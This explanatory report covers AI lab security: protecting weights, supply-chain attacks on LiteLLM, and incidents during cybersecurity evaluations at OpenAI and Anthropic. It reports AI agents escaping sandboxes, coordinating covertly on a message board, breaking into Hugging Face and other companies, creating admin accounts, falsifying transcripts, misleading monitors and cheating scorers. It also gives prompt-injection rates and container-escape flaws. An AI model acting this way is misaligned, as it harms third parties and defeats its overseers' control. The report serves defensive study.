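Each category is a separate route to the weights, so strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. Even if a lab patches every server on the day a fix appears, a bribed employee can still steal its weights.

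RAND also rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It assumed a victim with only basic security and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the ratings don't estimate how often weights get stolen. The report leaves out harms other than theft, such as poisoned training data, so it doesn't cover a flaw that lets someone alter a model without copying it.

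### The five security levels

RAND matched the five classes of attacker with five security levels (SLs). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures that limit damage from software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Fairly frequent updates, multifactor login, access limited to what each person needs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of copies, security reviews of suppliers |
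| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

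Under SL3, any code that handles the weights should offer only simple forms of access and include as little outside code as possible, all of it well established and highly trusted. Much of the software in common use fits these requirements poorly, such as an open-source inference server that fetches images from the web, decodes video and loads new weights on request. A lab aiming for SL3 would have to remove the features it did not need or write a smaller program.

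This rule exists because a determined attacker will probably find a bug somewhere. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against such an attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability." The attack surface is every part of a system that an outsider can send input to. On this view, fixing SGLang's pickle flaws one at a time helps less than removing the functions that accept pickle.

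RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless a lab drastically cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

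### Where labs stand and what they have promised

In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable and that many organizations already had many of the measures in the lower levels. In its 2026 report on algorithmic methods, which has a parallel set of five levels, RAND says the lower levels match industry practices that most leading AI developers "might already be implementing."

That is a cautious guess based on common practice, not on an inspection of any lab. Outsiders have difficulty checking it because a lab that published the details of its defenses would also help attackers. A company can reasonably keep its network layout secret, but then the public has to rely on the company's word or an auditor's.

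Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, commit the labs to stricter safety requirements for more capable models. RAND found in 2024 that such frameworks often named the attackers a model should be protected from but did not yet set out concrete security measures.

It is much easier for an auditor to check whether every copy of the weights is on a monitored server than to judge whether a lab could resist a criminal gang. But a lab can satisfy a checklist and still be vulnerable through a tool the checklist omits. RAND warns that its measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. A useful commitment would therefore specify which attackers the lab intends to resist and what measures it will take, and would include regular attempts by outside testers to reach the weights.

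### The two LiteLLM compromises

Attackers can also get into a lab by tampering with a package its developers already trust. The model gateway LiteLLM is an attractive target because it usually holds a key for each provider. Paganini (2026) reports in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. At its average rate, LiteLLM would be downloaded about 88,000 times in that period. The number of victims was probably far lower, because many users request a specific older version and automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

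The compromise apparently began with Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their automated testing and release system. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice, repeats LiteLLM's statement that it believed the attack came through Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the Trivy compromise to March 19 and links it to later attacks on npm packages, the security scanner KICS, and the Python package of the communications company Telnyx.

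A scanner is a good target for theft because it needs to read so much data. Trend Micro notes that scanners have legitimate access to configuration files, environment variables and the memory of the machine that builds the software. A lab that gives a scanner access to its release keys relies on the security of whoever maintains the scanner.

The malicious LiteLLM versions searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and configuration files. They also included tools for spreading through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster, and a backdoor for installing more software. The code did not target model files, so stealing weights would have taken a further step. An infected lab's losses would have depended largely on which systems the stolen credentials gave access to.

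The March attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official container image, because its build pinned its dependencies to specific versions. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system, adding isolated environments and stronger checks. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced the first release from the new system on March 30.

Seven months later, attackers compromised that system too. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, the system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on October 21. The release contained software for stealing credentials and running further code remotely. This time the malicious version also reached the registries that distribute LiteLLM's containers. Earlier versions and the private release for enterprise customers were unaffected.

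Digital signatures gave no protection in October because LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious version. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, which leaves attackers one less secret to steal. An intruder who controlled the release system could probably still obtain a valid signature.

Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have protected users from the March versions. It would also delay security fixes, and attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys within a day of one flaw's publication. A lab can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but someone has to decide quickly which ones are urgent and genuine.

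AI labs' own packages are targets too. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package that developers use to connect to Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the package, and that the same campaign hit more than 170 npm packages. LiteLLM avoided the attack because it connects to Mistral without the package. The attack put Mistral's customers at risk, but attackers can publish a package in a lab's name without access to the lab's model weights.

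### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was testing under a program in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents got in through third-party software used for routine work such as sales and administration.

Cathedral says its agents found a path into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, but that figure seems to leave out some earlier failures. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post.

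The agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says the systems also contained some business contacts and basic account records. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's replies, source code or model weights.

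That list does not mention algorithmic methods. RAND's 2026 report includes internal communications among the places where such methods exist, so messages about unreleased models could be valuable even if the weights were safe. Neither company has said whether these messages contained any algorithmic methods.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same route. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the program's rules and not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

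Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion looks. Cyber Daily's *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new AI firm to bolster US military cyber* (2026) reports that Cathedral was seeking US government contracts, and Anthropic depends on customers' trust. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, gave the most useful outside opinion after reviewing Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He said the researchers had found a significant problem. He considers connected third-party software a hard problem for every company, but thinks Anthropic could have managed it better.

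Neither company has named the software or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem was a coding error and how much was a connected application with more access than it needed. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disabled the software until its suppliers confirmed a fix, which suggests at least part of the fault was in the products. A patch would fix a coding error, but only Anthropic could decide how much of its data each product should be able to access.

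### From an ordinary flaw to stolen weights

To steal weights through a software flaw, an intruder must get into a tool, reach a copy of the weights, get them in readable form and send them out without being stopped. The earlier steps are well documented. Intruders have taken over Ray clusters and stolen cloud credentials through MLflow. The July flaw in SGLang, which let strangers request weights, made all four steps possible, but only on servers that had no API keys and could connect to the stranger's machine.

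Such a chain can start far from its target. RAND recounts that the attackers who breached the password manager company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. A lab that patches only its own servers could be vulnerable in the same way.

There is no confirmed theft of a leading lab's unreleased weights through a flaw of this kind. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral. The report's introduction does not connect either leak to a software flaw. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through ordinary business software but did not reach the weights.

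The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that states have not carried out such a theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It is somewhat better evidence that criminals have not, because they often have to reveal a theft to profit from it. Labs rarely publish which tools they run next to unreleased weights, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the known flaws would matter there. For example, SGLang lists xAI as a user, but that does not show whether xAI runs its unreleased models on it.

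Limits on outgoing data could still stop a thief who had taken over the inference server. The 405-billion-parameter model in vLLM's documentation takes up about 810 gigabytes, and the time needed to copy it depends on the limit:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 810 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 9.4 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 2.6 years |

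A thief who accepted a less accurate, compressed copy might cut these times to about a quarter. The limit has to be enforced outside the compromised server, or the intruder could turn it off, so RAND wants it built into hardware at SL4. Some of RAND's experts called the measure extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others said it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. It suits a server that returns only text better than one that returns video. It does not protect passwords or algorithmic methods, which can fit in a single message.

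Complete isolation is stricter still, but it depends on software and hardware that can have their own flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability, according to The Record.

At SL2, RAND recommends that staff confirm sensitive actions with a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. This offers little protection if an intruder takes over a computer where someone has already logged in. It also does not protect the credentials that automated jobs use, since nobody is there to touch the key.

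A lab can also encrypt stored weights and keep the key in dedicated hardware. Someone who copied the files from a storage server would then get unreadable data. But an inference server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls that server may not need the key.

Confidential computing narrows this gap. The processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that runs approved code. RAND's experts strongly agreed that it was the next step for weight security, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. It would protect the weights from an intruder who had taken over the scheduler or another program on the same machine, but not from one who exploited a flaw in the approved code. For example, if a lab moved all of vLLM into the protected area, any flaws in vLLM's image decoder would be inside it too.

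## Software flaws and the integrity of evaluations

AI labs test new models to find out what the models can do and which safeguards they need. The tests run on ordinary software, and a flaw in that software can make the results wrong even if nobody steals anything. In July 2026, flaws in a package registry also let models that OpenAI was testing break into another company's servers.

### What a score depends on

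An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model a task, carries out the actions the model chooses and scores the result. The actions normally take place in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach. In capture-the-flag, a common type of cybersecurity test, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to show that it succeeded.

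Passing an evaluation is good evidence of skill only if four conditions hold. The task must be solvable as written. The model must be unable to get the answer without doing the task, and unable to alter the scorer. The test environment must be what the testers believe it is.

| Condition | Examples of faults that break it | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The task is solvable | A missing file, or a practice system that is offline | Too low |
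| The answer is out of reach | Path traversal that exposes the answers, or SSRF that gives access to the internet | Too high |
| The model cannot alter the scorer | Unsafe deserialisation of the model's results, or prompt injection if the scorer is itself a language model | Too high |
| The environment is what testers believe | An open network connection, or a changed copy of the practice system | Either |

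A scorer has to read whatever the model produces, so it should accept only plain data, not pickle, and run on a separate machine that the model can't reach.

Training uses similar software, and OpenAI found cases there where the first two conditions did not hold. On May 8, 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but a flaw in the setup gave it access. It copied the original, and the scorer rewarded the copy. Rewarding cheating during training makes a model more likely to cheat again.

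### Correcting a score

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but reviewers then find that 10 of those passes are invalid because the model obtained the answers without doing the tasks. Its score falls from 60% to 50%.

That correction treats the ten tasks as failures, although the model might have solved some of them legitimately. Leaving them out gives 50 passes in 90 tasks, or 55.6%. The best solution is to fix the flaw and rerun the ten tasks, which would give a result between 50% and 60% if the other results stayed the same.

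Impossible tasks, by contrast, lower the score. If 20 of the model's 40 original failures were on tasks that nobody could solve, a fair score would exclude those too. The model would then have 50 valid passes on 80 solvable tasks, or 62.5%. The two errors almost cancel out in this example, so the original 60% looks about right even though 30 of the 100 results were wrong or meaningless.

A flaw can also make a result look more certain than it is. If a model passes half of 100 independent runs, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If a flaw lets the runs share answers, and groups of ten always pass or fail together, there are only ten independent results and the standard error is about 16 points.

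A score can be too low or too high, and which error matters more depends on how people use it. A lab that underestimates a model's hacking ability may release it with too few safeguards. An inflated score can mislead customers, or make one model look better than another that didn't cheat. A model that cheats by breaking into the harness has shown some hacking ability, but the score does not measure that ability.

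### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In June and July 2026, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The company turned off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package registry. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which could connect to the internet to download packages.

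Previously unknown flaws in Artifactory let agents reach the internet through it. The agents also used Artifactory to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Some then broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the tasks and clues about how OpenAI would score them.

The dates below come from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
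| June 27 | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert follows an Artifactory outage, and responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access through a different flaw |
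| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert, and nine days from the start of the intrusion, to work out what its agents had done. But the staff who investigated on June 27 had already found that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or how significant it was. They repaired Artifactory, and the evaluations restarted two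 days later.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

Alerts are particularly hard to interpret during a hacking test, because scanning a network and breaking into software may be part of the task. It helps to monitor an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out) as well as its network activity. OpenAI had monitors for this but was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident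 to improve its monitors.

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now also tells staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the evaluation would probably have stopped on June 27.

### The damage and the repairs

The agents got into Hugging Face through malicious datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They also took credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

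Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it verified that its published packages were clean. This matters because many developers download these files, and an attacker with the same access who wanted to cause harm might have tried to alter them.

The agents also damaged other tests by copying some private evaluation data into a public Hugging Face dataset. Future models could learn the answers from their training data, so a rise in their scores on those tests would be hard to interpret.

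An agent used a flaw, later numbered CVE-2026-66384, to replace Artifactory's stored copy of a trusted benchmark program with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the replacement. If one had, the testers would have unknowingly scored a different task from the one they had set.

On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI itself. The company had to rebuild the cluster, and responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or its products. In late August, its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold.

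JFrog released a fix in Artifactory 7.161. Cloud customers got it automatically, while those running their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to upgrade. Hugging Face closed the two routes in its dataset processing that had let the agents run code.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and points out that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That is fast, but the agents regained internet access on July 8 through a flaw that nobody had reported when OpenAI contacted JFrog two days earlier.

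OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but this gave little protection once agents could reach a shared service with internet access. Many research workloads also used the same Artifactory credential, so the tests were less separate than they seemed. OpenAI has since redesigned the isolation of its research systems.

### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations.

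The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the test machines connected to the internet. Claude did not have to exploit any flaw to get out. In its instructions, Anthropic had also incorrectly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

| Model | Runs | Consequence | When signs appeared that the target was real |
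|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually stopped |

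Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24 it had found the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organizations before it published its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had a working internet connection or in how many Claude came across a real system that looked like its target. The low rate also offers outsiders little reassurance, because a lab runs these tests many thousands of times and a single bad run can harm a real company.

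In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

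### Software failure or model misbehavior

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." Claude had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and Anthropic took this as the model's actual belief. On that reading, Claude was doing what the testers had asked, and the people who had left the connection open were at fault.

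Anthropic later withdrew much of that defense. Its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most of the repeated runs, so the original result may have been luck.

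Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them carry on, and to their willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks. Until it reports, the revised explanation rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own models.

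Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated the OpenAI case. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

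The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, disagree somewhat with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI (2026) described an attempt to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had been given impossible tasks and had the expected answers within hours. They kept going because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers.

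The software made the attack possible, but the agents' choices also mattered. OpenAI had set impossible tasks without meaning to, connected its sandboxes to a flawed service, and left its monitors off. Yet agents in the same environment behaved differently. Some read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part, while others wrote that it was probably unauthorized and continued.

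Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a third case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a UK AI Security Institute test after the testers had deliberately given it access. Models therefore acted harmfully after a software flaw at OpenAI, a configuration mistake in Anthropic's tests and an intentional connection at the institute. All three cases were hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weaker evidence of how these models behave in ordinary use.

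The best explanation is that both the software and the models failed. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face and the organizations in Anthropic's case, but it would not stop a model from cheating with something already inside the sandbox, as the agent that copied the software library did. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

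### How common broken tasks and scorers are

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Some of these may be very hard rather than impossible, but it can be difficult to tell because proving that a flaw is exploitable generally means exploiting it. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, and a model that solved 350 tasks would score 39% on the full set but 50% on the 700 solvable tasks.

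The unsolved tasks also affected how the agents behaved. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason longer.

ExploitGym's published design requires a model to find the right flag by exploiting the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. A model could therefore have passed by getting the flag some other way, and no one could have detected this from the score alone. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

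Anthropic found problems on a larger scale in its training environments, which, much like evaluations, each combine a task, a sandbox and a scorer. It froze changes to them for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks, configuration mistakes and scorers that a model could cheat. It restored those environments only after fixing them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer.

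To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models could cheat. In simulated tests, the resulting model would break out of its sandbox, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own scoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Language models simulated all the tools in these tests, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to real systems. It still suggests that a faulty scorer can do more harm in training than in an evaluation, because in training it can change the model itself.

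These counts don't show how much published scores should change. A flawed task affects a score only if a model exploits the flaw or fails because of it, and different models may do so at different rates. To work out the change, someone has to examine individual passes and failures, then rerun the affected tasks.

### Checking a test before and after it runs

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable in principle and to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision. Instructions should tell the model what it may not do, because a claim such as "you have no internet access" can turn out to be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

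Testers can easily confirm that a task is solvable if a person has already solved it, but this is much harder at the limit of what models can do, where unsolved tasks are often the most informative. One solution is to let a model report that a task seems impossible and give it credit if it is right. OpenAI is extending its use of scorers that reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. Testers would still need some tasks with known solutions to catch models that give up too easily.

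Impossible tasks can be useful if testers include them on purpose. Anthropic has added a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, to see whether a model will break the rules. On this task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Testers should score such tasks separately, because a model that correctly refuses to cheat would otherwise lose points for not solving them.

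Reviewing transcripts can catch invalid passes, but transcripts are not always accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they studied, although every case was a small test and easy to spot. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed to manipulate transcripts never affected what its scorers or monitors saw. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means something narrower, such as attempts to edit transcripts after they were recorded. A record that the harness keeps outside the sandbox is more trustworthy than one the agent can influence.

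AI reviewers can also be misled. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. Wijk and colleagues had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Having people read a sample in full gives some idea of how much an AI review misses.

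### What a report should disclose

A reader can't judge a score without knowing how the testers produced it. A useful report would include at least the following:

- *The harness and scorer*, with any differences from the published benchmark. OpenAI's simpler scorer changed what a pass on ExploitGym meant.
- *Instructions and safeguards.* OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym when it used the harness and instructions from ChatGPT.
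- *Network access*, both intended and actual, and how the testers checked it. Anthropic's tests had a connection that neither company knew about.
- *Attempts and reasoning limits* for each task, since a model with more time has more chances both to solve a task and to cheat.
- *Broken or unsolved tasks*, and whether the score includes them.
- *Invalid passes*, with the original score, the corrected score and the method of correction.
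- *The search for problems*, including which runs it covered. Anthropic's first count of three incidents was accurate only for the transcripts it had searched.

Outside reviewers should also disclose the limits of their work so that readers can take them into account. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the break-in. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

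A lab can't publish everything, because full transcripts could reveal test answers, unpatched flaws or confidential research. It can still give outside reviewers access to the private material, publish the totals, and state what it withheld.

Those reviewers must then protect the material, and they too depend on conventional software. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. It also reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

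## Containing deployed agents when their software has flaws

A company can limit what a deployed agent does in three ways. It can train the model to avoid harmful actions. It can set permissions in the agent framework, which then refuses some commands or asks a person to approve them. It can isolate the agent's code so that it can reach only certain files, programs and networks.

A code execution flaw in an agent framework can make the framework's permissions useless. The model's training may not help either, because an intruder's code can run without the model. When both fail, isolation alone has to contain the damage.

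### Why permissions and training can fail

Suppose a framework holds a database key that can read and change records, and only the framework's code stops the agent from changing them. An attacker who exploits a code execution flaw, like those in Langflow, can bypass that restriction by running commands with the framework's permissions and using the key directly. A read-only key would still offer protection, because the database itself would reject the change.

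Permissions can also fail when the framework has no such flaw. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carries out each action.

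Training lowers the chance of a harmful action but can't rule one out. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark. The rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt each time. A developer may also misjudge how well training has worked. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as Claude's in the 2026 testing incidents.

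Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, has similar limits. Anthropic reports that it misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so there was little to indicate that they were malicious. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on file access and outgoing traffic would have reliably stopped the attack.

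### What isolated code shares with its host

The main types of isolation differ in how much access they give the agent's code to the kernel of the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Programs use these by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel.

| Type of isolation | How it works | What it shares with the host |
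|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The operating system blocks a program's access to some files, networks or system calls | The kernel, and any files the rules allow |
| Container | Programs get their own view of files, processes and networks | The kernel |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program answers most of the sandbox's system calls | The kernel, but through far fewer system calls |
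| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel runs on simulated hardware | The physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |

Containers are convenient because they start quickly and can hold everything a program needs. But a flaw in the host's kernel can let code escape from any container on that machine. In July 2026, agents escaped from a container at OpenAI with the help of a published flaw in the Linux kernel. Operators therefore need to update the host as well as the software inside the container.

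gVisor greatly reduces the direct contact between sandboxed code and the host's kernel, so the code can reach fewer kernel flaws, though gVisor can have flaws of its own. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because an intruder who takes over its kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. The virtual machine's simulated devices can also have flaws, so small virtual machines include only the devices they need.

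All four types also expose whatever the operator shares. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can open a folder chosen by the user. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the virtual machine protects the rest of the computer but not that folder.

### The measured costs of isolation

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation in each of three products. Code in the claude.ai chat service runs in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses process limits on the developer's computer, and Cowork uses a full virtual machine. Anthropic describes the process limits as low-latency and lists start-up time as a drawback of the other two, but it gives no timings.

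Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them carefully. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets Claude change files in the project but blocks network access by default. This made the product safer and also more convenient, since the number of requests fell by 84%.

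At first, all of Cowork's agent software ran inside a virtual machine, so any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model and chooses actions onto the host, and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That is reasonable for harmful code that the model writes, but a code execution flaw in the part that moved would be more serious than before, because it would affect the user's computer directly.

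Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit inside it, broke when it changed, and sometimes needed programs on the host. Users and administrators therefore have to treat each server like any other software they install.

Isolation can also hide an intrusion from defenders. Companies that tested Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where it runs. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but admits that this does not replace live monitoring.

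### Flaws in container software

A container runtime is the program that sets up and starts containers. One of the most widely used is runc, which Docker and many Kubernetes systems rely on. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, November 2025) announced three flaws that could let code escape from a container: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881.

The first two flaws involved links that could lead runc to the wrong file, a mistake related to path traversal. The third arose from an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw, according to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025). Updating runc fixes the flaws. For the second, OSV's *CVE-2025-52565* lists fixes in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3.

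AI companies often need NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The toolkit has repeatedly had race conditions, in which something changes between the time a program checks it and the time the program uses it.

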